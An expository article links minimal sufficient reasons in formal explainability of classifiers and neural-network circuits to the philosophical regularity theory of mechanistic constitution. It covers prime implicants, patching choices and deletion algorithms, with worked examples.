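# Minimal sufficient reasons in neural networks and the regularity theory of constitution

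## Minimal sufficient conditions in logic and in theories of mechanism

A condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome occurs whenever the condition holds. It is minimally sufficient if, in addition, removing any part of it would make it insufficient. Two fields base central definitions on this idea. Researchers in formal explainability, a branch of computer science that uses logic to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, look for minimal sets of input values that guarantee a model's output. In the philosophy of science, defenders of the regularity theory of constitution use minimally sufficient conditions to define which parts of a system belong to the mechanism behind something the system does, such as which cells in the eye belong to the mechanism of colour vision. Both approaches could be applied to artificial neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through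 the joint activity of their internal parts.

### Implicants and sufficient reasons

A Boolean function takes variables with the values 0 and 1 and returns 0 or 1. A literal is a variable or its negation. The literal a holds when the variable a is 1, and ¬a holds when it is 0. A conjunction of literals, such as a ∧ ¬b ("a and not b"), is an implicant of a function if the function returns 1 on every input where the conjunction holds. It is a prime implicant if removing any one of its literals leaves a conjunction that is not an implicant.

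*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives the example of a function that returns 1 when a and b have the same value. The function's prime implicants are a ∧ b and ¬a ∧ ¬b. Neither literal can be dropped from a ∧ b, because whether the values match depends on both variables.

Showing an implicant that is not prime takes a slightly richer function. The tutorial *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) uses (x ∨ ¬z) ∧ ((x ∧ z) ∨ y), where ∨ means "or". The output equals x when z is 1 and y when z is 0. The conjunction x ∧ y ∧ ¬z guarantees an output of 1, but x is unnecessary because the output depends only on y when z is 0. Dropping x leaves y ∧ ¬z, which is prime. The function has two other prime implicants, x ∧ z and x ∧ y. The conjunction x ∧ y guarantees an output of 1 because the output always equals either x or y, and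 both are 1.

A prime implicant is minimal, meaning that no proper subset of its literals is an implicant. It is also minimum only if no implicant has fewer literals. In the function x ∨ (y ∧ z), both x and y ∧ z are prime implicants and therefore minimal, but only x, which has a single literal, is minimum.

Prime implicants describe a function as a whole. To explain one particular output, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, kept only the conjunctions that are true of the input in question. A Bayesian network classifier computes the probability of a class from a set of features and answers yes when the probability reaches a threshold. Whatever arithmetic goes on inside, it amounts to a function f from feature values to yes or no. Let v be the input and s a set of feature values. Then s explains the output f(v), on their definition,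 if:

- s contains only values that the features have in v;
- f returns the same output as f(v) on every input that agrees with s, whatever values the other features take;
- no proper subset of s meets both of these conditions.

Shih and colleagues called such a set a PI-explanation, where PI stands for prime implicant. It is a prime implicant of f if the output is 1, or of the negation of f if the output is 0, and the input must satisfy it. The switch function is small enough to list every case.

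| x, y, z | Output | Minimal sets of values that fix the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | {y=0, z=0} and {x=0, y=0} |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | {x=0, z=1} and {x=0, y=0} |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | {y=1, z=0} |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | {x=0, z=1} |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | {y=0, z=0} |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | {x=1, z=1} |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | {y=1, z=0} and {x=1, y=1} |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | {x=1, z=1} and {x=1, y=1} |

The same object has two other names. One is "abductive explanation", because Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at it through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. They encode the model as a formula F, the input's feature values as a conjunction C and the prediction as E, and then look for a minimal part of C that, together with F, entails E. Their version covers any model that a constraint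 solver can reason about, including neural networks, and the features can be integers or real numbers. In one of their examples, a model returns 1 unless both of two integers are zero or less. Given the input 3 and 2, it returns 1, and there are two minimal explanations, one that the first integer is 3 and the other that the second is 2. Any positive integer in place of 3 would also guarantee this output, but an explanation of this kind can only keep a feature at its given value or drop it, not widen the value to a range.

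Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, adopted the third name, "sufficient reason", for Shih and colleagues' PI-explanations, noting that an earlier paper had used it too. They wanted a term that would fit with "necessary reason" and "complete reason". They also proved that every output has at least one sufficient reason, and that two inputs which share a sufficient reason must receive the same output. However, two inputs can receive the same output without sharing a sufficient reason. In their example, a classifier admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a high grade average, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she is a first-time applicant without work experience. The classifier admits both,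 but they share no sufficient reason for admission.

A sufficient reason guarantees the output without exception, whereas an "anchor", a popular relative, is a set of feature values that makes the same output very likely. An output seldom has only one sufficient reason. Shih and colleagues describe a different admissions classifier, which admits a student who has work experience and good grades, passed the exam and is applying for the first time. That output has three sufficient reasons, one consisting of work experience and grades and the others of three features each. All three are minimal, but only the pair is minimum. (In their introduction, Shih and colleagues write loosely of the "smallest subset" of features, but their formal definition requires only that no proper subset suffices.) The number of sufficient reasons grows quickly. For a classifier that guesses the party of a member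 of the US Congress from 16 votes, they found 30 sufficient reasons behind its output for a single Republican, the shortest of which involved nine votes.

### Mechanisms and their constituents

Around the turn of this century, many philosophers of science came to think that fields such as biology and neuroscience explain things mainly by describing mechanisms, rather than by deriving events from laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) broadly defines the mechanism for a phenomenon as consisting of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon.

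"Responsible for" covers two relations. We can explain why a balloon expands by citing an earlier event, such as its being heated, which is causal, or etiological, explanation. We can also cite what happens inside the balloon as it expands, where the gas molecules move faster and strike the wall harder. This is constitutive explanation, and the parts whose activity explains the phenomenon are its constituents.

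Philosophers distinguish constituents from causes on several grounds. A cause, such as flipping a switch, is a separate event from its effect, the light coming on, and happens first. A mechanism is present at the same time as the capacity it realises, as Couch (2011) points out in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, and it ensures that capacity in a stronger sense than a cause ensures its effect. A whole and its working parts also depend on each other, since neither can change in the relevant respect unless the other does, whereas an effect depends on its cause but not the reverse.

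Something can be a part without being a constituent, so a theory of constitution has to supply a principle for telling which parts are constituents. Couch's example is the human eye's capacity to discriminate colours. Retinal receptors contribute to this capacity, but waste products that float through the inner eye do not, though they are also inside the eye.

Carl Craver gave the best-known answer, "mutual manipulability", in 2007. As Baumgartner and Casini (2025) summarise it in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, a part's activity is a constituent of a phenomenon if one can change the activity by intervening on the phenomenon as a whole, and change the phenomenon by intervening on the activity. A drug that dilates the pupil alters the eye's discrimination of brightness, and blocking the light that enters the eye alters the pupil, so the pupil is a constituent of brightness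 discrimination. Critics reply that nobody can intervene on a whole without also altering some of its parts, so the clean top-down intervention the test requires is impossible. Craver, Glennan and Povich have since revised the account in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), and Baumgartner and Casini defend a rival, the No De-Coupling theory.

Couch objects instead that manipulation experiments give researchers evidence that a part is relevant but do not explain what relevance is. To explain it, he uses J. L. Mackie's analysis of causation. A short circuit that burns down a house is not sufficient for the fire, which also needs oxygen and something combustible, and it is not necessary for house fires in general, since a toppled lantern can start one. The short circuit is an *i*nsufficient but *n*onredundant part of an *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient condition,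 which Mackie abbreviates as an INUS condition.

Couch defines a relevant part of a mechanism in the same words, but replaces causation with realisation. The part is insufficient because, for example, receptors cannot discriminate colours without the rest of the apparatus. It is nonredundant because the capacity would not have been present without it on the occasion in question. The whole mechanism is sufficient for the capacity but unnecessary, because a differently built mechanism could realise the same capacity. If a structure ABCD realises a capacity F, and only A, B and C are needed on that occasion, then A, B and C are constituents and D is not.

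Backup parts make "nonredundant" harder to apply. If one kidney filters a certain quantity of blood, but the other would have filtered it had the first failed, then the first seems not to have been necessary. Couch replies that the kidney that did the filtering was necessary on that particular occasion, given how the filtering in fact took place. The reply is reasonable, but it presupposes some way of telling which kidney did the filtering, and removing one and measuring the total will not always reveal that.

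The philosopher Harbecke had published a more formal definition in 2010. It concerns types of activity and not single occasions. A mechanistic type is a kind of thing doing a kind of thing, such as oxytocin acting in the circuits around the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. Its instances are the regions of space and time where that happens. A type φ constitutes a type ψ if and only if three clauses hold:

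1. φ belongs to a minimally sufficient condition of ψ. That is, φ together with some further types, written X₁, guarantees ψ, and the guarantee lapses if any member of the combination drops out.
2. The combination φX₁ is one member of a disjunction φX₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ … ∨ Xₙ of minimally sufficient conditions, and the disjunction is minimally necessary for ψ. So ψ never occurs unless at least one of the disjuncts does, and no disjunct can go without making that false.
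3. When φ and X₁ occur together, their instances are parts of an instance of ψ, and that instance of ψ is in turn part of their instances taken together.

Clause 1 excludes redundant parts, as Couch's "nonredundant" does. Clause 2 allows different mechanisms to realise the same phenomenon but requires at least one of them to be present whenever it occurs. Couch has no explicit counterpart to this clause, though his word "unnecessary" allows for alternative mechanisms. Clause 3 requires the mechanism and the phenomenon to occur in the same place at the same time, and it prevents the phenomenon from extending into regions where no part of the mechanism is active.

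Harbecke applies the definition to an experiment by Domes and colleagues, who gave people either oxytocin or a placebo through the nose 45 minutes before a brain scan. On his reading, the kind of amygdala activity that matters for empathy and trust appeared only with the higher oxytocin levels. He thinks the researchers could infer from this that oxytocin partly constitutes that activity, if the two groups were alike in all other relevant respects. The activity also requires other things, which X₁ stands for and the experiment leaves unspecified. A comparison like this bears mostly on clause 1. Establishing clause 2 would require knowing that the list of alternative mechanisms is complete.

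Clauses 1 and 2 also apply to causes, so only clause 3 distinguishes constitution from causation. In *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*, Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt (2024) describe a modern regularity theory of causation on which a cause is part of a minimally sufficient condition of its effect, and that condition is part of a minimal disjunction of such conditions.

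The theory is also deterministic: whenever a complete mechanism is present, so is its phenomenon. Harbecke counts this in the theory's favour because cognitive scientists treat a neural mechanism and the phenomenon it underlies as inseparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the theory with "impeccable empiricist credentials" but regards its ability to handle individual mechanisms, as opposed to types, as still to be tested.

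### A network as a function and as a graph

A feedforward neural network passes numbers in one direction through a series of layers. In the common kind, described by Ignatiev and colleagues, each layer receives a list of numbers x and computes Ax + b. The entries of the matrix A (the weights) and the list b (the offsets) come from training. The layer then replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU, and passes the new list to the next layer. Each entry in this new list is the activation of one neuron.

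Darwiche's tutorial treats classifiers, such as decision trees, Bayesian networks and neural networks, as functions from inputs to classes when explaining their decisions. Sufficient reasons depend only on which output the function gives for each input.

Internally, the network is a graph, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges. Its components are the neurons and edges, and in larger networks they can also include bigger units such as whole layers. Networks with very different graphs can compute the same function. The function that returns 1 when a and b match is again an example. One small network computes it with two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(a + b − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(1 − a − b, 0), and outputs h₁ + h₂. The neuron h₁ is active only when both inputs are 1, and h₂ only when both are 0. Another network uses k₁ = max(a − b, 0) and k₂ = max(b − a, 0), and outputs 1 − k₁ − k₂.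 Its hidden neurons detect mismatches, and its output is 1 unless one of them is active.

The two networks agree on every input, so they have exactly the same sufficient reasons. When a and b are both 1, the only sufficient reason in either network is the pair of values {a=1, b=1}. But the networks differ internally. If removing a neuron means setting its activation to 0, then on this input the first network needs h₁ but not h₂, while the second gives the right answer without either. To give the right answer on all four possible inputs, each network needs both of its hidden neurons. Even a complete list of sufficient reasons therefore cannot show which components contribute to the output. Input values are also poor candidates for constituents, because they are set before the network computes anything, as causes precede their effects.

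The logic carries over to components more easily than the sufficient reasons do. Let each variable stand for the presence or absence of a component, instead of the value of an input feature, and let the function return 1 when the network still behaves as it should. A prime implicant of that function that mentions only present components is a minimally sufficient set of components, which is very close to what clause 1 of Harbecke's definition describes. Clause 2 corresponds to a disjunction of prime implicants with no superfluous member. In the switch function, for example, x ∧ y is superfluous because x ∧ z and y ∧ ¬z already cover every case. Clause 3 has no counterpart in the logic. This comparison is an inference from the definitions and does not appear in the works that give them.

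The two literatures have nearly connected in print twice, both times through a third field, configurational analysis, which infers causes from tables that record which conditions were present in which cases. In one instance, Gorji and Rubin, writing on explainability, list earlier uses of prime implicants: simplifying electrical circuits, diagnosing faulty devices, finding the combinations of events that make a system fail, modelling gene networks and, in the social sciences, identifying minimal combinations of causal conditions. The last of these uses is configurational analysis.

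Mierau and colleagues, who come to configurational analysis from philosophy, find "virtually no connection" between the debate on mechanisms and the work on Boolean methods for inferring causes. They call this unexpected because the analyses of constitution and causation are so similar. When they ran the two standard configurational programs on data that a two-level mechanism would generate, the programs returned 32 and 160 solutions. None was a model of a multi-level mechanism, because the programs treated relations between levels as ordinary causal ones. Mierau and colleagues wrote a program that does produce such models, but its user has to state in advance which factor belongs to which level. This fits Harbecke's account, because clause 3 requires part-whole facts, which a table of what suffices for what does not contain.

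Their data tables describe mechanisms like those in biology and cognitive science. A trained neural network is in some ways an easier case, because anyone with a copy can inspect all its components and connections and switch them off. Does computing minimal sufficient sets for such a network apply the regularity theory's definition of constitution?

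## Choosing the behaviour, the candidate parts and the range of variation

Whether such a computation fits the definition depends partly on the behaviour, candidate parts and range of variation the analyst chooses beforehand. A minimal sufficient set is drawn from those parts and must suffice for the behaviour while everything outside the set varies over that range. Different choices can give different minimal sets for the same network, and some choices rule out a claim about constitution from the start.

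### The behaviour

The narrowest behaviour is one output on one input, which is what a sufficient reason explains. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call such an explanation local. A global one must hold for every input. Leaving minimality aside, a set S of features is globally sufficient if

f(x_S ; z_S̄) = f(x) for all inputs x and z,

where (x_S ; z_S̄) takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. The values of the features in S may differ from one input to the next, but the list of features that settles the output must stay the same.

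The switch function, which returns x when z is 1 and y when z is 0, shows how much more global sufficiency demands than sufficiency on a single input. On the input x=0, y=1, z=0, the values y=1 and z=0 are enough to fix the output. The only globally sufficient set is {x, y, z}, because x matters when z is 1, y matters when z is 0, and z matters whenever x and y differ. A global reason can omit a feature only if that feature is redundant on every input, so, as Bassan and colleagues note, global reasons often include nearly all the features. Requiring only that the output stay the same with high probability shortens the reason, but a condition with exceptions does not meet clause 1 of Harbecke's definition.

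Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) make a similar distinction for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, run with the remaining components removed or fixed, and it is faithful if it reproduces the full network's output over some domain. They call a circuit local if the domain is a finite set of known inputs and global if the domain is all possible inputs.

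A theory about types of phenomena needs more than one input, because a single input can show at most what was needed on one occasion. That may be enough for Couch's definition, which concerns occasions, but clause 2 of Harbecke's definition says that the phenomenon *never* occurs without one of the listed mechanisms. In the network that detects matches with two hidden neurons, h₁ for a pair of 1s and h₂ for a pair of 0s, activity in either neuron is sufficient for an output of 1. Anyone who looked only at the input 1, 1 would find the condition that involves h₁ and miss the one that involves h₂.

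Researchers who study language models usually choose something in between, a task with a dataset of prompts. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers assembled a circuit for this task by hand from 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text.

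The behaviour to be explained could be naming the right person, or it could be whatever GPT-2 small does with these prompts, including its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the full model with the hand-built circuit and several circuits found by algorithms, holding everything outside each circuit at its average activation. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. When the researchers restored a selection of omitted heads at particular positions in the sentence, the hand-built circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a fresh set of prompts, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The restored heads could therefore be constituents of the model's choice of name without being constituents of its success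 at the task.

Averages over a dataset also hide exceptions, so working on average does not make a set of parts sufficient in either field's sense. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much of the model's preference for the right name the IOI circuit recovers. The circuit came close to the full model on average, but recovered far too much or far too little on many individual prompts.

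The choice of prompts can also change the circuit without changing the mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models, keeping a simple copying task fixed and varying only how common the copied words and word fragments were in the models' training data. Circuits for rare and common items contained different edges, but they worked on each other's items. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

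### The candidate parts

Minimality is relative to a list of candidates. If the candidates are input features, the result concerns causes of the output at most. If they are internal components, the analyst must also choose how finely to divide the network. Adolfi and colleagues use single neurons, which they consider closer to how the network computes, although larger units would simplify the search. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used neurons for a network that reads handwritten digits. For three other image networks, they used convolutional filters, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image, to keep the search manageable and the result readable. A minimal set of filters may still contain neurons that aren't needed, because the search only tries removing whole filters.

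*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows how much the grain matters, using five language models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. The coarse-grained candidates were attention heads and MLP blocks (the feedforward networks inside each layer), between 234 and 1,188 per model. The fine-grained candidates were the neurons inside the blocks, more than 200,000 per model. The coarse circuits were consistent across examples of a task. With one of the two search methods, units that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single example. But these circuits were hardly specific to the task, since disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. With neurons, disabling the task's own circuit did far more damage than disabling another task's, but the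 share of recurring units fell to 3.9%.

Both results are awkward for a regularity theorist. A block that every task depends on could satisfy Harbecke's definition for each task, because his three clauses don't require a constituent to be specific to one phenomenon. But identifying that block would reveal little about how the model adds numbers. Neurons that rarely recur are specific enough, but a claim about types built from them would need a very long disjunction in clause 2.

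Edges are finer parts than units, because replacing an edge changes what one later unit receives, whereas replacing a unit's output changes what every later unit receives from it. Researchers sometimes select a circuit edge by edge and then test it with all the outgoing edges of the selected units in place. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Much of that accuracy came from connections that the circuit was supposed to exclude.

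### Inputs that cannot occur

For input features, the strictest range is all completions, where the features in the set keep their values and the others take every possible combination of values. With real-valued features such as pixels, the analyst can instead use a ball, which contains all inputs within a chosen distance of the original. Which sets count as sufficient then depends largely on the radius. If the radius is so small that the output never changes inside the ball, the empty set is already sufficient, so the explanation names no features.

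Another option is to count only inputs that can occur. Suppose a model computes x₁ AND x₂, and the two features are always equal in the data.

| x₁, x₂ | Output | Can occur? | "If it can occur, the output is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |

The pair {x₁=1, x₂=1} is the only sufficient reason for the positive output over all completions, because changing either value makes the output 0. Over inputs that can occur, x₁=1 and x₂=1 each suffice alone, because whenever one of the two features is 1, the other is too.

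Gorji and Rubin turned this idea into a general definition. They leave the function undefined on inputs that break the constraint, and they count a conjunction as an implicant if the function never returns 0 where the conjunction holds. They also proved that existing algorithms can find these reasons unmodified when run on the formula "constraint implies function". In the example, this formula is the last column of the table and equals x₁ ∨ x₂, whose prime implicants are x₁ and x₂. Treating impossible inputs as negative cases, using "constraint and function", returns the pair again, and in general it gives the least concise reasons. With the implication, every ordinary sufficient reason contains a constrained one, so adding the constraint never makes the shortest reason longer.

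Since x₁=1 and x₂=1 are true of exactly the same possible inputs, Gorji and Rubin would treat them as equivalent and report either one. This is fine for describing which cases receive a positive output, but not for finding out what the model uses. A model that copied x₁ would give the same output as this one on every input that can occur, as would a model that copied x₂. Only the outputs on impossible inputs show that this model uses both.

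In larger problems, we also have to specify which inputs can occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) does this with a second classifier, a detector that accepts an input if it belongs to the intended context. A set of features then suffices if every completion that the detector accepts receives the same output. The paper's example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. A few pixels may guarantee the answer "0" among images of those two digits but not over all completions, because filling in the other pixels with part of a cat could produce "1".

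A detector may be much more complicated than the model being explained. Amir and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, explaining a model relative to a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. For a linear classifier, when all completions are allowed, a fast algorithm can decide whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features. If a neural network detector restricts the completions, the question becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and most complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP. If the model is itself a neural network, the question is already Σ₂ᵖ-complete without a detector, and adding one does not move it to a higher class. In practice a detector only approximates what can occur, so the guarantee may fail for possible inputs that the detector wrongly rejects.

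### Factors that never vary separately

Philosophers who want to infer constituents from data also face missing combinations. Harbecke's method compares situations that differ only in the factors under test and records whether the phenomenon occurs. For several factors at once, it needs a table with every combination of presence and absence. But the constituents of a mechanism often cause one another. If F₂ causes F₄ and F₄ causes F₇, then F₇ does not ordinarily occur without F₂. An experimenter could force F₇ to occur, but on Harbecke's account that spoils the comparison, because the situations would then differ in something other than the factors under test. The table therefore lacks some rows, just as the data in the AND example lack 0, 1 and 1, 0.

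Harbecke replies that experimenters should test factors together only if none is a causal descendant of another. He calls a set of such factors a "mechanism slice" if they all belong to the mechanism. In an example with seven constituents, five sets meet the condition and would break it if any other factor were added. Testing each of these sets in turn identifies all seven constituents, although no single test includes them all. The experimenter has to know beforehand which factors are causally independent, and Harbecke admits that his method does not supply this knowledge. He also admits that no real experiment can control every other difference between the situations.

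He developed this reply for neuroscience, and both admissions matter less in a trained network. The graph shows which neurons feed into which, so the analyst can test the neurons of one layer together in a plain feedforward network, and can hold everything else exactly constant. But causal independence in his sense does not guarantee complete variation. h₁ and h₂ are in the same layer and neither affects the other, yet no input activates both, because both depend on a and b. The analyst can make both active only by overwriting an activation, which is an intervention and not an observed regularity.

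### Replacement values for components

Overwriting activations is called patching, or ablation when the purpose is to remove a component. Three replacement values are common:

- Zero patching sets the activation to 0.
- Mean patching sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resample patching sets it to the value it takes on another input.

The two small networks that detect whether a and b match show how much depends on this choice. One outputs h₁ + h₂ and the other 1 − k₁ − k₂, and both return 1 on the input 1, 1. Here a set of hidden neurons suffices if the output stays within 0.3 of 1 when the other neurons are patched. Mean patching replaces each of those neurons' values with its average over the four possible inputs. With resampling, the set must suffice whichever input supplies the values.

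| Patching | Minimal sets, network with h₁ and h₂ | Minimal sets, network with k₁ and k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | {h₁} | the empty set |
| Mean | {h₁} | {k₁} and {k₂} |
| Resample | {h₁, h₂} | {k₁, k₂} |

On this input k₁ and k₂ are both 0, so zero patching changes nothing. Each is 1 on one of the four inputs, so its mean is 0.25. Replacing one by its mean lowers the output to 0.75, which is within the tolerance, and replacing both lowers it to 0.5, which is not. Resampling can set either to 1, and the output then drops to 0.

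The usual objection to zero patching is that zero is arbitrary. The network may never have produced it at that point during training, so later components may respond in ways unrelated to losing the information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) supports this objection with experiments in which the circuit needed more components to maintain performance under zero patching than under mean patching.

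Mean patching stays closer to normal activity, but the average itself may never occur, as with k₁, which is always 0 or 1. Like resampling, it also removes only what varies across the dataset. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only the positions of the characters. These positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them unchanged and the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero patching destroys them and the edge becomes indispensable. They likewise advise zero patching for an IOI circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, and mean patching for one that takes that decision as given. The patching value therefore helps to define the behaviour. Similarly, in Mackie's short-circuit example, if oxygen is present in every case an investigator compares, the investigator will not discover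 that the fire depends on it.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling "probably the most principled" option because every replacement is an activation that occurs naturally, but its combination with the retained activations may not occur naturally. If h₁ keeps its value of 1 from the input 1, 1 and h₂ receives its value of 1 from the input 0, 0, the output is 2, which the intact network never returns. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that this is a general risk. For instance, if a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside. Such a state is the internal counterpart of an impossible input, but it does not always mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) offers test cases for separating harmful departures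 from harmless ones.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that patching a component deletes information it carried and may also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting false or inconsistent information. To reduce spoofing, they patch in the constant that does the least damage to performance on the task. For the median component in GPT-2 small on IOI, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero patching, 33.0% as much as mean patching and 17.7% as much as resampling, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from spoofing.

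Setting a component to its best constant is a good way to measure how much it matters, but a weak test of whether a circuit is sufficient. A sufficient reason fixes the output whatever the other features are, so by analogy a sufficient circuit should work whatever the other components do. Success with one favourable constant shows only that the other components can be set so that they don't interfere.

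### Signs of a bad choice

A reason that is too long to read can be a sign of a badly chosen range. Gorji and Rubin accept that prime implicants are generally long when there are many variables, but the range can also add to the length. They trained a decision tree on records of head-injury patients, with a separate yes-or-no variable for each age group and each category of the other measurements. For one patient, the reason had four conditions when they considered all completions, but three were enough when they required everyone to belong to exactly one age group. When they counted impossible patients as negative cases, the reason also included separate conditions ruling out the categories to which the patient did not belong.

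Redundancy of that sort is a sign that impossible inputs are affecting the result. In a classifier for finished games of noughts and crosses, one of the reasons they found without constraints requires both that the top-left square contain an X and that it not contain an O. Removing impossible boards can lengthen the list of reasons. For one board, they found 8 reasons without constraints, 11 after ruling out squares with two symbols, and 46 after also requiring that the players had taken turns.

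A circuit result that changes with the patching value is the sign to look for. Zhang and colleagues scored the hand-built IOI circuit at 0.956 under mean patching and 0.644 under resampling, on a scale where the full model scores 1. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports that zero and mean patching gave similar results for some operations on strings of text but not for others. Many of the zero- and mean-patched circuits that Hadad and colleagues found failed once the patched values could vary over a continuous range. But Li and Subramani, who used zero patching in their main experiments, found that their conclusions about coarse and fine circuits held when they repeated the work with mean patching.

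## Finding a minimal sufficient set of inputs

Once an analyst has chosen the behaviour, the features and the range of variation, a short procedure finds a minimal sufficient set of inputs for any model. Almost all the effort goes into repeatedly checking whether the output can change when a given set of features keeps its values and the others vary.

### The deletion algorithm

The procedure starts with every feature fixed at its value in the input, which is always sufficient, and tries to free the features one at a time. As Ignatiev and colleagues describe it, the steps are:

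1. Free the next feature, so that it can vary together with all the features freed so far.
2. Ask a solver for values of the free features that change the output.
3. If there are none, leave the feature free. If there are some, fix the feature again and keep it.
4. Return to step 1 until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

Take a model with four binary features that outputs 1 when 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 4. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1) the total is 8, so the output is 1. Every weight is positive, so the total is lowest when all the free features are 0, and it then equals the sum of the fixed features' weights. A set of features is therefore sufficient exactly when its weights add up to at least 4. If we write each feature as its number, the minimal sufficient reasons are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. The table shows the algorithm's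 steps for two different feature orders.

| Order | Feature tried | Features still fixed | Lowest possible total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | {2, 3, 4} | 5 | free |
| | 2 | {3, 4} | 3 | keep |
| | 3 | {2, 4} | 3 | keep |
| | 4 | {2, 3} | 4 | free |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | {1, 2, 3} | 7 | free |
| | 3 | {1, 2} | 5 | free |
| | 2 | {1} | 3 | keep |
| | 1 | {2} | 2 | keep |

The first order returns {2, 3} and the second {1, 2}.

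The algorithm needs to test each feature only once. If a set of features is sufficient, so is any larger set that contains it, because fixing more features only rules out possibilities. It follows that no subset of an insufficient set is sufficient. In the first run, the algorithm keeps feature 2 because {3, 4} is not sufficient. Any later set without feature 2 would be a subset of {3, 4}, so it would not be sufficient either.

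This argument depends on letting the free features take every value in the range. Suppose we instead set them all to 0. Take the function that returns 1 when a and b match, and the input a=1, b=1. With neither feature fixed, the values are 0, 0 and the function returns 1. With only a fixed, the values are 1, 0 and it returns 0. Fixing another feature can therefore make a sufficient set insufficient, so a single pass would no longer be reliable.

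Each feature that the algorithm keeps comes with a counterexample. For feature 2 in the first run, the solver could return the input (0, 0, 1, 1), whose total is 3. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), a system for explaining neural networks, shows users these counterexamples alongside the explanation, since the search produces them anyway.

The order also affects how the result should be interpreted. Feature 1 has the largest weight, yet it is missing from {2, 3}. It is irrelevant only in that the output no longer depends on it once features 2 and 3 are fixed. The algorithm will return any given sufficient reason if it tries that reason's members last, and in this model every feature belongs to at least one sufficient reason. Clause 1 of Harbecke's definition requires membership of only one minimally sufficient condition. A single run can therefore show that a feature meets such a requirement,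 but showing that a feature fails it takes all the sufficient reasons or a separate argument.

### Minimal and minimum sets

All four sufficient reasons in the example have two members, so each is minimum as well as minimal. If we raise the first weight from 3 to 4, feature 1 becomes sufficient alone, but a search in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 still frees it first and returns {2, 3}. This set is minimal, since neither member can be removed, but it is twice as large as necessary.

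Ignatiev and colleagues use a different algorithm to find a minimum set, working upwards from small sets. Each time a candidate set fails, the solver returns a counterexample that differs from the input in certain features. Any sufficient set must include at least one of those features, because otherwise the counterexample would still be possible. The algorithm keeps a list of the differing features from each counterexample, and always tries a smallest set that includes at least one feature from every list.

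In the original example, the algorithm first tries the empty set, and the solver might return (0, 0, 0, 0), which gives the list {1, 2, 3, 4}. It then tries {1}, and the counterexample (1, 0, 0, 0) adds the list {2, 3, 4}. The other single features fail in the same way. By then no single feature appears in every list, so the algorithm moves on to pairs and succeeds with {1, 2}. No smaller set can work, because none contains a feature from every list. The algorithm used six questions, compared with four for deletion. With more features, the number of questions can grow exponentially, whereas deletion always needs one per feature.

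### Compiling the model

One way to answer the solver's question is to translate the whole model once into a logical form that makes such questions easy to answer. Shih, Choi and Darwiche did this for Bayesian network classifiers in the 2018 paper that defined PI-explanations. Darwiche (2020) points out in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* that a purely logical representation can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a classifier with discrete inputs, even one that computes with probabilities or weights.

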